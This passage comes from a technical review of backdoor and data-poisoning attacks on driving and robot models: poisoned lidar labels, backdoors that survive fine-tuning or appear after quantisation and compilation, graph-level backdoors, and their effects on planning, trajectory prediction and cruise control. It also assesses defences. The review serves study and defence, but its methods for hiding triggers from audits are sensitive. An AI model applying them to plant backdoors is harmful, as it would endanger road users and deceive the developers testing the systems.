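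To test whether people would notice the fakes, the researchers recruited 50 participants online and asked them to mark every vehicle in 50 scans that contained 213 fake ones. Participants identified a fake in only 13.5 percent of the observations. Professional labellers might do better, particularly if told to look for odd clusters instead of vehicles. On KITTI, the disguise lowered the success rate at 14 percent poisoning from 92 to 75 percent. In the road test with the cargo bag, the difference was only two points, 94 percent against 96.

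Both methods depend on a difference between what a person sees and what the network processes. An audit that only checks labels against the original recordings, as the studies of KITTI and Udacity did, would not be enough to find either.

### Whether data augmentation cleans poisoned data

Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding altered copies of its examples, such as flipped, rotated or cropped images. Some researchers have suggested that this technique, called data augmentation, also weakens poisoned data. This is plausible because cropping may remove a trigger at the edge of an image, and artificial examples may reproduce what most of the data has in common and lose the few unusual cases. But a flipped picture of a stop sign with a sticker still shows the sticker, so augmentation can also give the attacker more poisoned examples.

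Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, tested the claim on three-dimensional shapes. They used two classes of objects from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed models, with 3,000 files for training and 600 for testing. They poisoned only one class, at rates of up to 40 percent, by deleting a random half of the points in each poisoned file and keeping the correct label.

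They then compared two classifiers. They trained the first directly on the partly poisoned files. For the second, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the poisoned class, which the classifier then learned from the GAN's output. A GAN learns to produce artificial examples that resemble its training data. Both classifiers had the same number of training files, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times.

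| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate without the GAN | Attack success rate with the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The GAN increased the damage at each of these rates. The success rate is the number of additional objects of the poisoned class that the classifier missed, divided by all 600 test files. Only 300 of those files belonged to that class, so a rate of 17.6 percent corresponds to about 106 extra misses, or 35 percent of the objects the attack could affect. Without the GAN, the equivalent figure is about 12 percent.

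The result is enough to reject the general claim that augmentation cleans poisoned data, but it is much weaker evidence about backdoors in cars. The experiment had no trigger, so it measured a general loss of accuracy. Its data consisted of isolated objects from two classes, without roads, traffic or real lidar scans. A poisoning rate of 40 percent is also far higher than most attackers could achieve in a public driving dataset. Lazrag and colleagues replaced a whole class with a GAN's output, which is a much more drastic step than flipping or cropping, and they tested neither of those.

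They also estimated a 13 percent probability that the poisoned data would affect a vehicle's decision-making with the GAN, compared with 4 percent without it. They based these figures on a diagram of how the vehicle's functions depend on each other, setting some of the links by hand, and did not observe any driving decisions.

The lidar study with the cargo bag offers more direct evidence about driving data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added correctly labeled scans of cars with balls, cylinders and boxes on their roofs. These scans resembled the triggered ones, so the network could no longer lower its loss simply by ignoring every car with something on top. When the added scans were as numerous as the poisoned ones, the attack's success rate fell from 94 to 77 percent. Using only box-shaped objects, which were more like the cargo bag, reduced it to 72 percent.

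The backdoor became weaker but still worked in most cases, even though the researchers knew that the trigger was on the roof and roughly what shape it was. A developer would have to guess both. More varied training data is useful for other reasons, and it makes sense to include vehicles with loaded roofs, but relying on augmentation to remove a backdoor would be unwise.

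## Backdoors in pretrained models that survive fine-tuning

A developer who downloads a backdoored model will usually train it further on their own recordings, which the attacker has not tampered with. This clean training overwrote the backdoor in some experiments and left it almost intact in others. In one experiment, the backdoor became active only after the clean training. The outcome depends largely on which weights the training changes.

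### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

Developers often freeze the backbone, keeping its weights fixed and training only the later layers. This saves computing time, and the backbone's general features, such as edges and shapes, are useful for most tasks. But if the backbone contains neurons that detect a trigger, freezing it preserves them.

Those neurons can also survive when the developer freezes nothing. Suppose a weight w carries the output a of a trigger neuron to the next layer. For each example, training changes the weight by

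Δw = −η · a · δ

where η is the step size and δ is how strongly the loss responds to the input of the receiving neuron. On clean images the trigger neuron outputs almost nothing, so a is close to zero and w barely moves. Fine-tuning can still damage the backdoor indirectly, because changes in earlier layers alter what reaches the trigger neuron, and many training recipes shrink all weights a little at each step.

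### From American to Swedish road signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor in their American sign network would survive fine-tuning. They simulated a user adapting the network to Swedish signs, which have five classes instead of three. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they did the same with an American network without a backdoor.

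| Swedish network derived from | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |

The sticker alone lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points. If it had about the same effect on the backdoored network, the backdoor accounts for the other 10.8 points of that network's drop, or roughly four fifths. Comparing the two networks only on triggered images gives a smaller gap of 8.6 points, because the backdoored network was 2.2 points more accurate on clean images. A developer who chose between them by clean accuracy would therefore have picked the backdoored network.

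The averages hide large differences between classes. On warning signs, the sticker cut the honest network's accuracy by 17.3 points and the backdoored network's by 22.6, so most of that loss did not come from the backdoor. On mandatory signs, the figures were 4.8 and 22.3 points.

Retraining greatly weakened the backdoor. The American network had classified only 1.3 percent of triggered signs correctly before retraining. The trigger neurons still responded to the sticker afterwards, but the new final layers had never learned to turn that response into a wrong classification.

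An attacker can compensate by making the trigger neurons respond more strongly before releasing the model. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20, the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered images fell to 45.1 percent. That is about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2 percent, and it is the 25 percent drop given in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3 percent, which a developer might notice if they had an honest network for comparison.

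### When every layer can change

Freezing the convolutional layers made the attacker's task easier. An older attack called Latent hides its backdoor in layers that the attacker expects the user to freeze. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that Latent succeeded 99 percent of the time when the user froze the convolutional layers and never when the user trained every layer. The paper's own attack remains effective when the user trains the whole model.

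The attacker first trains the backbone on both the backdoor and a task similar to the victim's. They then train it further to suppress the backdoor, so the published model ignores the trigger. When the victim fine-tunes the model on clean images, the backdoor returns. Testing the downloaded model for the backdoor before fine-tuning would therefore find nothing wrong, even if the tester knew the trigger.

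In one experiment, the attacker planted a backdoor in a ResNet-50 backbone using one collection of aerial and satellite photographs, and the victim fine-tuned the backbone on another. The trigger made the fine-tuned model label 87 percent of pictures that didn't show car parks as car parks, excluding those it already mislabelled that way without the trigger.

On microscope slides with only two possible answers, tumour or no tumour, the usual definition of attack success counts every healthy slide that the model correctly calls healthy as a success for the attacker. The stricter definition excludes those slides. The older Latent attack scored 57 percent by the usual definition but 1.9 percent by the stricter one, while Poison-then-Hide scored 92 percent by the usual definition and 72 percent by the stricter one.

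Camera-based driving detectors often start from a ResNet too, but Jin and colleagues used no driving data. Their trigger was also a digital pattern added to the image, which is harder to reproduce on a street than a sticker or a traffic cone. The attacker has to guess the victim's task and target class well enough to collect similar images, but these are fairly easy to guess for a car maker.

### Backdoored robot arms

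The best evidence on vision-language-action models comes from robot arms that follow instructions such as "put the carrot on the plate". *BadVLA* (2025) trains the part of the model that processes camera images so that a scene containing a trigger, such as a red mug, produces very different features from the same scene without it. It then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean examples. The arm works normally until the mug appears, and then fails at its task.

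BadVLA's own tests suggested that the backdoor would survive retraining on new tasks, with average success rates of 91 to 98 percent. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) got much lower rates, between 32 and 45 percent in simulation. They object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. Whether the user also keeps the image-processing part of the model frozen may explain the disagreement.

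Zhou and colleagues' own attack, INFUSE, starts by finding out which parts of a model fine-tuning hardly changes. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and compared each module, such as the vision backbone or the language model, before and after. They used three measures:

- Change in the weights: D = (1/N) Σ |θ′ − θ|, where N is the number of weights in the module and θ and θ′ are a weight's values before and after fine-tuning.
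- Change in the weights that matter most: F = (1/N) Σ |θ′ − θ| · √I, where I is large for weights that strongly affect the model's errors.
- Change in the features: A = 1 − CKA, where CKA is a similarity score that equals 1 if the module represents the same inputs in an equivalent way before and after.

INFUSE put three measures of how much each module changed during fine-tuning on a common scale and averaged them. The vision backbone, the language model and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output a robot arm's movements and read its current position. INFUSE therefore trains the backdoor into the stable modules and freezes the others, using demonstrations in which the arm makes the wrong movements when an object such as a blue mug is present.

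An ablation that varied only the backdoor's location supports this explanation. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 95.3 percent of the time when the backdoor was in the stable modules, 42.2 percent when it was in the whole model, and 10.8 percent when it was in the modules that change most.

| Model and test, after clean fine-tuning | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulated LIBERO tasks | 95.3% | 31.7% |
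| π0.5, simulated LIBERO tasks | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulated SimplerEnv tasks | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real Franka robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

Zhou and colleagues' abstract reports 91.0 percent for INFUSE and 38.8 percent for BadVLA in simulation, the means of the three simulated tests. The conclusion and other parts of the paper give 95.3 and 31.7 percent, which cover only OpenVLA on LIBERO and so exclude π0.5, the model on which INFUSE did worst in simulation.

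Success here means that the arm fails at its task, which is easier to achieve than a particular movement of the attacker's choice. The rate is the share of the normal model's successes that disappear when the trigger is present, reduced if the backdoored model also does worse without it:

ASR = (1 − b₁ / n₁) · (b₀ / n₀)

Here b and n are the task success rates of the backdoored and normal models, with the trigger (1) and without it (0). On the real arm, the normal model completed 29.3 percent of its attempts. The INFUSE model completed 28.3 percent without the trigger and about 5 percent with it. The rate of 79.8 percent therefore comes from an arm that failed most of its attempts even without the trigger.

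### Whether the result carries over to Alpamayo

Alpamayo has a broadly similar design, but all of Zhou and colleagues' evidence comes from robot arms. Their findings would apply to a driving model only if several conditions also held there.

The developer's fine-tuning would have to leave Alpamayo's backbone nearly unchanged. This is plausible if the developer is adapting the model to a new car, but less so if they train all 34 billion parameters on thousands of hours of video from a new country. Developers can check this by using the same three measures to compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. A backdoor would be most likely to survive in a module that hardly changed, though the lack of change is not itself a sign of tampering.

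The trigger would also have to work at a distance, in changing light and among many other objects, and its effect would have to last long enough to change what the car does. A mug on a table fills far more of the image than a mug-sized object beside a road. The driving world model that Shuai and colleagues attacked is closer to the driving case, because its backdoor can affect a separate planner that uses the model's output.

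Finally, the backdoor would have to pass from Alpamayo to the smaller student model that runs in the car. If the student starts from random weights and learns to copy Alpamayo's paths on recordings without the trigger, the backdoor may well disappear, because those paths contain little information about it. The backdoor is more likely to survive if the trigger is an ordinary object that appears in the recordings, or if the student starts from some of Alpamayo's weights.

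Further training can also introduce a new backdoor. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, a model learned by trial and error alongside a downloaded agent. The agent's behaviour corrupted only 3 percent of the training data, yet the resulting backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time at its peak. A developer who uses a simulator such as AlpaGym would face a similar risk if downloaded models controlled the other road users.

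### Backdoors that appear on the vehicle's computer

After fine-tuning a model, developers also round its weights to save memory, a step called quantisation. For example, rounding to one decimal place turns 0.14 into 0.1 and 0.16 into 0.2. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose weights so that these small errors together create a backdoor, while the trigger has no effect on the unrounded model.

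*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated an attack of this kind on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. At full precision, the model classified about 83 percent of clean images correctly, the same as a model with an ordinary backdoor. After the weights were rounded to 8 bits each, the trigger worked more than 90 percent of the time.

An attacker can also tamper with the compression step instead of the downloaded model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor by choosing whether to round each weight up or down, without further training. The attack is stronger at 4 bits than at 8 because coarser rounding allows larger changes, but it can reach a success rate of nearly 100 percent at 8 bits.

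Quantisation does not reliably destroy ordinary backdoors either. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that they still worked more than 99 percent of the time at 8 bits. Five detection methods found two backdoors in ten attempts at full precision, but none at 8 bits. Two detections are too few to measure how much quantisation weakened the methods, but a developer shouldn't assume that a test of the original model covers the compressed one.

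After quantisation, a program called a compiler translates the model into fast instructions for a particular processor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that this step can activate a backdoor even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilers merge calculations to save time, so they may replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are mathematically equal, but computers round after each step, so the results can differ slightly. In the ordinary models that Chen and colleagues compared, the difference was always less than a millionth.

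The attack places a threshold inside the network so that the tiny difference between the original and compiled models decides whether a signal passes. When the trigger is present, the signal stays below the threshold in the original model but rises above it in the compiled one, where later layers turn it into the output the attacker chose.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers. The trigger worked about as often as expected by chance before compilation and 97 to 100 percent of the time afterwards. The original and compiled models gave the same prediction for more than 99.9 percent of clean images. In a test on one small classifier, the attack also worked 100 percent of the time with TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for its own processors.

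The attack can depend on the compiler and processor. One version succeeded 99.8 percent of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor, but only at chance level with the other five combinations of compiler and processor. A developer who tests the model on a server with different software could therefore miss the attack, so the final tests should use the same compiled model that will run in the car.

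Fine-tuning on clean data before compilation removed most of the backdoor's effect. On three classifiers, the attack's success rate fell from about 100 percent to 24.4, 18.4 and 4.8 percent, compared with 10, 10 and 1 percent for models without a backdoor. The danger is therefore greatest for a developer who compiles a downloaded model without training it further.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

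A model's computation graph specifies its operations and how data passes between them. An attacker can add a branch that overrides the normal output when it detects a trigger. HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) introduced such an attack, called ShadowLogic.

HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* lists the ResNet classifier, the YOLO object detector and the language model Phi-3 among the models HiddenLayer worked on. According to SecurityWeek, the altered YOLO failed to detect a person when the trigger was present. The YOLO demonstration is the closest of these attacks to a driving system, because none of the compression and compilation experiments above used an object detector.

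HiddenLayer says that these backdoors persist through fine-tuning, which is plausible because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment on a similar attack in which researchers replaced all the weights and retrained the network on clean images from ImageNet, a large photo collection. The backdoor in the network's structure still worked 96.2 percent of the time, while the success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor in the weights fell below 2 percent.

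A model's graph is easier to inspect than billions of weights. In HiddenLayer's *Persistent Backdoors*, the clean small camera model had a single path from input to output, so an added branch would stand out. Larger networks have many legitimate branches, so a developer would need to compare the graph with one built from trusted source code.

The file format also determines what an attacker has to alter. The camera model was in ONNX, a format for finished models that stores the graph with the weights. Alpamayo's safetensors files contain no graph, so an attacker would have to alter either the code that defines the model or a version the developer has already exported for the car.

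### Removing a backdoor and what it costs

Training a new network from random weights is the most dependable remedy for a backdoor in the weights, judging by the survey's figure of less than 2 percent. A car maker could probably do this for a ResNet backbone if it had clean images and a trusted graph. Retraining Alpamayo would also require NVIDIA's private training data. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes retraining large vision models as prohibitive.

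Longer fine-tuning is cheaper, but it helps only if it changes the weights that hold the backdoor. Training every layer eliminated the Latent attack, so a developer who has frozen the backbone could start by unfreezing it. This takes more computing power and can damage useful general features if the new dataset is small. It also doesn't guarantee removal, since training every layer activates the Poison-then-Hide backdoor.

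Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) tested pruning against BadNets backdoors in a classifier of small photographs. The trigger still worked 32 to 37 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was only 76 to 78 percent. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) found that pruning clearly reduced the success of the paper's own attack only after removing many neurons, which also substantially lowered clean accuracy.

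Distillation can repair a model as well as shrink it. In one version, called neural attention distillation, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the original to give weight to the same parts of the image as the copy. This cut accuracy on clean images to 69 percent in one setting of the experiments on small photographs. Another version uses a separate clean model as the teacher, but a developer who has a clean model of the same quality could use it instead of repairing the suspect one.

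Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, including pruning and distillation. Six either could not reliably remove the backdoor without substantially reducing accuracy or stopped working after further fine-tuning on clean data. The seventh detected the backdoor and repaired the model, but it works only on CLIP models, which are trained on images and captions. Developers should therefore repeat any backdoor test after each round of training.

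A backdoor is much easier to remove when the developer already knows the attack. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* reports almost complete removal from CLIP models when the attack is known, while keeping 96 percent of clean accuracy on average. A developer who only suspects a backdoor would first have to find the trigger.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) says that most of these methods were made for classifiers, and that common pruning methods transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, the network design behind most language models.

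Dunnett and colleagues also describe earlier research that found several data-poisoning attacks on detectors work less well than reported. Attacks that change an object's class often leave the correct detection in place alongside the false one, and attacks meant to hide objects often fail even when the attacker poisons a very large share of the data. An attacker who controls the whole training process can reliably achieve both effects, so a downloaded detector is a greater concern than a few poisoned images in a dataset.

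Their repair method needs only the suspect detector and a small clean dataset. It searches for slight changes to the pixels inside an object's box that make the detector miss or misclassify the object, since such changes are likely to exploit the same weakness as the trigger. It then trains the detector to recognise the object despite them. On three detectors, including YOLOv5, this reduced attack success while preserving more correct detections than methods designed for classifiers. The method does not address backdoors that make a detector report nonexistent objects, which could cause a car to brake needlessly.

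## From false perception to unsafe driving

A car may still avoid a crash when its detector misses a pedestrian, because some parts of the driving system between the detector and the brakes can correct the mistake. Whether they do depends mainly on how long the error lasts and on whether anything else in the car observes the road independently.

### Why a missed object may not matter

A camera records many images a second, and a program called a tracker links the detections from one image to the next. If the detector finds a stop sign and then loses it for a moment, the tracker keeps the sign on its list and estimates its position. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, uses that list.

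Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how well this protects a car. They printed stop signs with patches that earlier researchers had designed to fool untampered detectors. They filmed the signs on a road from 4 to 45 metres away, then gave a simulated car the same detection rates. The most effective patch had a 71 percent success rate against the detector alone, but none of the patches made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

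Braking distance explains the result. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One patch hid the sign from the YOLOv3 detector in most images taken from more than 20 metres away. But between 15 and 20 metres, the detector found the sign in 90 percent of images, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop.

The 71 percent figure also overstates the effect of altering the sign. It is the share of images in which the YOLOv2 detector missed the altered sign, averaged over nine distance ranges. YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and by the same calculation it missed the unaltered sign 66 percent of the time.

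Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed patches that accounted for the car's braking and how large a sign appears at each distance. The rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points, so the earlier failures don't show that tracking will defeat a better attack.

A backdoor may be harder for a tracker to correct than those first patches were. The simulation dropped detections at random, which makes long gaps rare. A detector that misses 60 percent of images at random will miss ten in a row only 0.6 percent of the time. The lidar detector described earlier missed a car with a cargo bag on its roof in 96 percent of scans, and at that rate it would miss ten in a row about two thirds of the time.

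When an error occurs also matters. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a car-racing game by imitating recorded driving. They added a small red square to 2.3 percent of the training images, all showing moments when the recorded driver accelerated. The model then accelerated almost every time the square appeared.

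Showing the square at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. When the researchers chose moments at which the model strongly favoured some other action, the score fell to −4,732. Accelerating on a straight stretch does little harm, but in a bend it can send the car off the track. An attacker on a public road could not measure how strongly the model favoured each action, as the researchers did, but could place a trigger just before a bend.

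### Other sensors and the emergency brake

Many cars have an automatic emergency brake that is separate from the planner. It calculates the time left before a collision by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) added such a brake to a simulation of OpenPilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. The brake starts to act when the time left, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. It brakes with full force when the time left falls below the speed divided by 9.8.

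Suppose a car travelling at 50 miles per hour (22.4 metres per second) approaches one travelling at 30. The gap closes at 8.9 metres per second. When the gap is 20 metres, 2.2 seconds remain before collision, just below the 2.3-second threshold for full braking. If an attack makes the car ahead appear 38 metres further away, one of the errors that Chen, Xiao and colleagues injected, the brake calculates 6.5 seconds. It does not engage, because that is above its first threshold of 5.9 seconds.

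An emergency brake with its own radar would still measure the correct distance of 20 metres. Some cars have one, but in others the emergency brake relies on the same predictions as the rest of the system, and some vehicles switch it off while driver assistance is active. Chen, Xiao and colleagues simulated all three arrangements and concluded that independent sensors are critical. They imitated attacks by changing the outputs of an untampered model, so the finding should also apply to a backdoor that produces the same wrong distance.

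Attacks on steering were harder to counter. Very alert drivers prevented more of these accidents, but the standard driver in the simulation took 2.5 seconds to react. At 50 miles per hour, a car covers 56 metres in that time.

Two different sensors may not be independent if their models learned from the same labels. A driving dataset can use one three-dimensional box to mark a pedestrian for both camera and lidar, so an attacker who deletes the box could train both models to miss that pedestrian. Both sensors would also have to detect the trigger, which they might if it were a large object on a car's roof. These studies did not test an attack on both sensors at once. Poisoned labels would not affect a radar braking system that uses no trained model.

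### When one model goes from camera to path

In a system with separate perception and planning, engineers can compare the objects that the camera model finds with those from lidar. Newer systems, such as Alpamayo, use one model to turn images into a path, or link several networks that exchange features instead of lists of objects. Those features are numbers that don't explicitly list objects, such as a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, that engineers could check against another sensor. If the developer has included a separate safety system, it can still check the finished path for obstacles.

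In BadDreamer (June 2026), Shuai and colleagues attacked a linked system of this kind. Its first part, VaViM, is a world model that predicts the next frames of front-camera video. The second, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal features to choose a path.

The researchers fine-tuned VaViM on 28,130 nuScenes records, each with four past frames and four future ones. In the poisoned records, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the past frames but left the future frames unchanged, so the rider was missing from them. From these examples, VaViM learned to predict that such a rider is about to vanish.

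The poisoned share was 5 percent, which would be about 1,400 of the training records, but the paper's appendix gives 1,707 poisoned records for each pass through the data. That is 6.1 percent of the training records, or 5 percent of the combined total when the 6,019 validation records are included. The difference may only reflect how the researchers calculated the percentage. But if they also trained on the validation records, the clean scores below would be too favourable.

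They then froze VaViM and trained VaVAM on clean recordings, using the paths human drivers had taken. In the test, they counted the prediction as wrong if no rider appeared in any of the four predicted frames, and the action as unsafe if the car should have slowed or stopped but its path continued forward.

| Training data for VaViM | What the past frames showed | Rider missing from prediction | Unsafe action | Both |
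|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yellow rider in all four | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | Yellow rider in all four | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow rider in all four | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Clean | Partial triggers included | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| 5% poisoned | Partial triggers included | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |

The partial-trigger tests include clips in which the rider appears in only some of the past frames. The backdoor worked less often on these clips but still worked on most of them, so a rider briefly hidden behind a van could probably still activate it.

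### Why the action module fails

The system calculates a path in two steps:

H = F(X)

path = G(H, c)

Here X stands for the camera images, F for the world model, H for its features, G for the action module and c for the route command. The action module never receives the images. It learned from clean training data to avoid a rider when the features indicate one and to drive on when they indicate a clear road. When the trigger is present, the world model produces the features of a clear road, so the action module drives on. A developer could inspect the action module and all its training data and find nothing wrong.

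The rates in the table fit this explanation. With the clean world model, the action was unsafe in about two thirds of the cases where the rider vanished from the prediction, but in only 6 percent of the others. With the 5 percent poisoned model, the figures were 93 and 55 percent. The 55 percent figure comes from few cases, because the rider seldom remained in the prediction, but it suggests that the features can be corrupted even when the predicted video still shows a rider. If so, monitoring the video would miss some failures.

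Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned model did better than the unpoisoned one on clean inputs. A score measuring how much generated frames differed from real ones fell from 29.5 to 22.8, and the error of the best of ten proposed paths fell from 37.2 to 33.8. A developer choosing between the two models by these scores would have picked the poisoned one.

Similar objects sometimes activated the backdoor. The system made both errors 25 percent of the time with a rider in blue and 31 percent of the time with a yellow bicycle. Shuai and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the backdoor is specific to the yellow rider. It largely is, but at these rates the poisoned system might still fail around ordinary cyclists often enough for test drivers to notice.

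BadDreamer is good evidence that a false prediction can pass from one network to the next, but much weaker evidence about crashes. The researchers used one system, whose only sensor was a front camera, and inserted the riders digitally. They say they did not measure collisions in a simulator where the car could react, although one illustration's caption describes a collision. Their threshold for continuing forward is also low, at 1.0 (presumably metres). Even a car braking hard from 30 kilometres per hour would travel further than that before stopping.

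It is also unclear how many clips the rates are based on. The appendix lists 28 validation clips with the rider for the 5 percent model, but 92.5 percent of 28 is not a whole number.

### False predictions about other cars

Attackers can also plant a backdoor in the model that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, used the recent movements of the nearest car as the trigger. In the poisoned examples, they altered these movements slightly and replaced the car's real future path with a false one, such as a turn towards the automated vehicle. They then bent the lanes on the map so that the false path appeared to follow the road.

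The researchers poisoned 5 percent of the training examples and tested six models on recordings from nuScenes and Argoverse, another driving dataset. They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned model's prediction was more than 1 metre worse than a clean model's on the same triggered scene. This comparison excludes errors that the odd movement would have caused anyway. Success rates ranged from 74 to 93 percent, depending on the model and on whether they measured the error along the whole path or only at its end. For HiVT, the most accurate model on Argoverse, the average error was 0.75 metres on clean scenes and 3.67 metres on triggered ones.

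The researchers chose 1 metre because a car 1.7 metres wide has about that much room on each side in a 3.7-metre lane. But their measure counts errors in every direction. A prediction that places another car a metre too far to the left could make the automated vehicle swerve, while an error of a metre forward along that car's own lane would often make no difference.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not connect the models to a planner, so the study doesn't show how a car would respond. The models use only the last two seconds of movement, so their predictions should recover once the trigger is more than two seconds old, unless the attacker repeats the manoeuvre. Two seconds of wrong predictions can still cause an accident in dense traffic.

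### Traffic manoeuvres, balloons and graffiti

Three other attacks target models that choose or recommend an action. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used coordinated movements of two other cars as the trigger in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used everyday objects as triggers for BadVLMDriver, the attack they describe in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined graffiti on a wall with a question translated, for example, from English into Chinese in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*.

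| Study | Trigger | What the attacker poisons | Test setting | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Feng and colleagues | Two cars that pass, overtake or brake in a set pattern | Actions and rewards in 10% of the recorded driving | Closed-loop simulator | The car fails to reach its destination in 56–100% of runs |
| Ni and colleagues | Balloon, football, traffic cone, rose or fire hydrant | The model itself, which the attacker supplies | Edited nuScenes images and real photographs | A dangerous instruction for 57–90% of edited images and 65–92% of photographs |
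| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Graffiti and a translated question | 2.5–10% of the training examples | Questions about nuScenes images | The attacker's chosen answer 87% of the time for the smaller model and 90% for the larger |

Of the three attacks, only the one by Chen, Feng and colleagues lets a wrong decision change what happens next. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded drives and a reward for each action. In the poisoned drives, they replaced the correct action with a sudden left turn and altered the reward. Without the attack, a clean model reached its destination in all of the easy runs but failed to in 23 percent of the medium ones and 18 percent of the hard ones. The simulator gave the model a ready-made description of its surroundings, so the experiment did not test whether real sensors would register the manoeuvre accurately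 enough.

The researchers also had to prevent accidental activation, because a developer would reject a model that failed in ordinary traffic. In the first version, the model often made the dangerous turn when only one car passed, and similar harmless manoeuvres caused failures in 78 to 100 percent of runs. Adding examples of such manoeuvres with the correct response reduced the rate to 13 percent or less.

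For BadVLMDriver, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two general-purpose vision-language models on 3,000 edited street images and their unedited originals. In the best-known result, one model recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 photographs of people holding balloons. The results for footballs and cones come from only 25 photographs each. These results are evidence that real objects can activate a backdoor learned from edited images, but the models only produced text. In a car, a planner would have to turn "accelerate suddenly" into a path, and it might not do so if a person were in the way.

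The graffiti attack depended mostly on the translated question. Graffiti alone succeeded 30 percent of the time on the smaller model and 12 percent on the larger one, while the translated question alone succeeded 85 and 95 percent of the time. An attacker would therefore need a way to change the question. That may be possible in a car that accepts spoken requests, but in many designs the developer's software would always send the model the same question in the same language. The individual success rates are also all multiples of 5 percent, as they would be if the researchers had used only 20 triggered examples.

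### Poisoned data in a simple controller

An attacker can also target the controller without altering perception or planning. The controller turns a planned speed or position into braking, acceleration and steering. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues attacked controllers for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. These controllers have only a few adjustable numbers, which engineers often set using recorded driving data. The researchers altered this data so that the resulting controller would overreact to disturbances at one particular frequency.

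They did this by increasing the largest amplification at any frequency:

‖G‖∞ = max over ω of σ(ω)

Here ω is the frequency of a disturbance, such as a car ahead repeatedly speeding up and slowing down, and σ(ω) is the most the controlled car can amplify it. The effect is like pushing a swing in time with its motion. At other frequencies the car follows traffic normally.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the victim followed an ordinary car, which followed the attacker. The attacker sped up and slowed down in the chosen rhythm, the middle car copied the motion, and the victim eventually hit the middle car. The victim crashed in every run when the attacker's acceleration was between 3.5 and 5 metres per second squared. At 3 or below, it crashed in 33 percent of runs with one type of controller and 78 percent with the other. Clean controllers never crashed in these tests.

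The attack also worked with small robot vehicles in a laboratory. The victim crashed in half the runs when the attacker changed speed by 0.25 metres per second, and in every run when the change was 0.5 metres per second or more. The robots travelled at about 1 metre per second, and Burbano and colleagues did not give the victims an evasive manoeuvre or a system to detect unusual behaviour.

### Recorded data, simulation and real vehicles

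A test on recorded data can show that a backdoor changes a model's output, but only a closed-loop test can show whether the car then recovers from its mistake or makes it worse.

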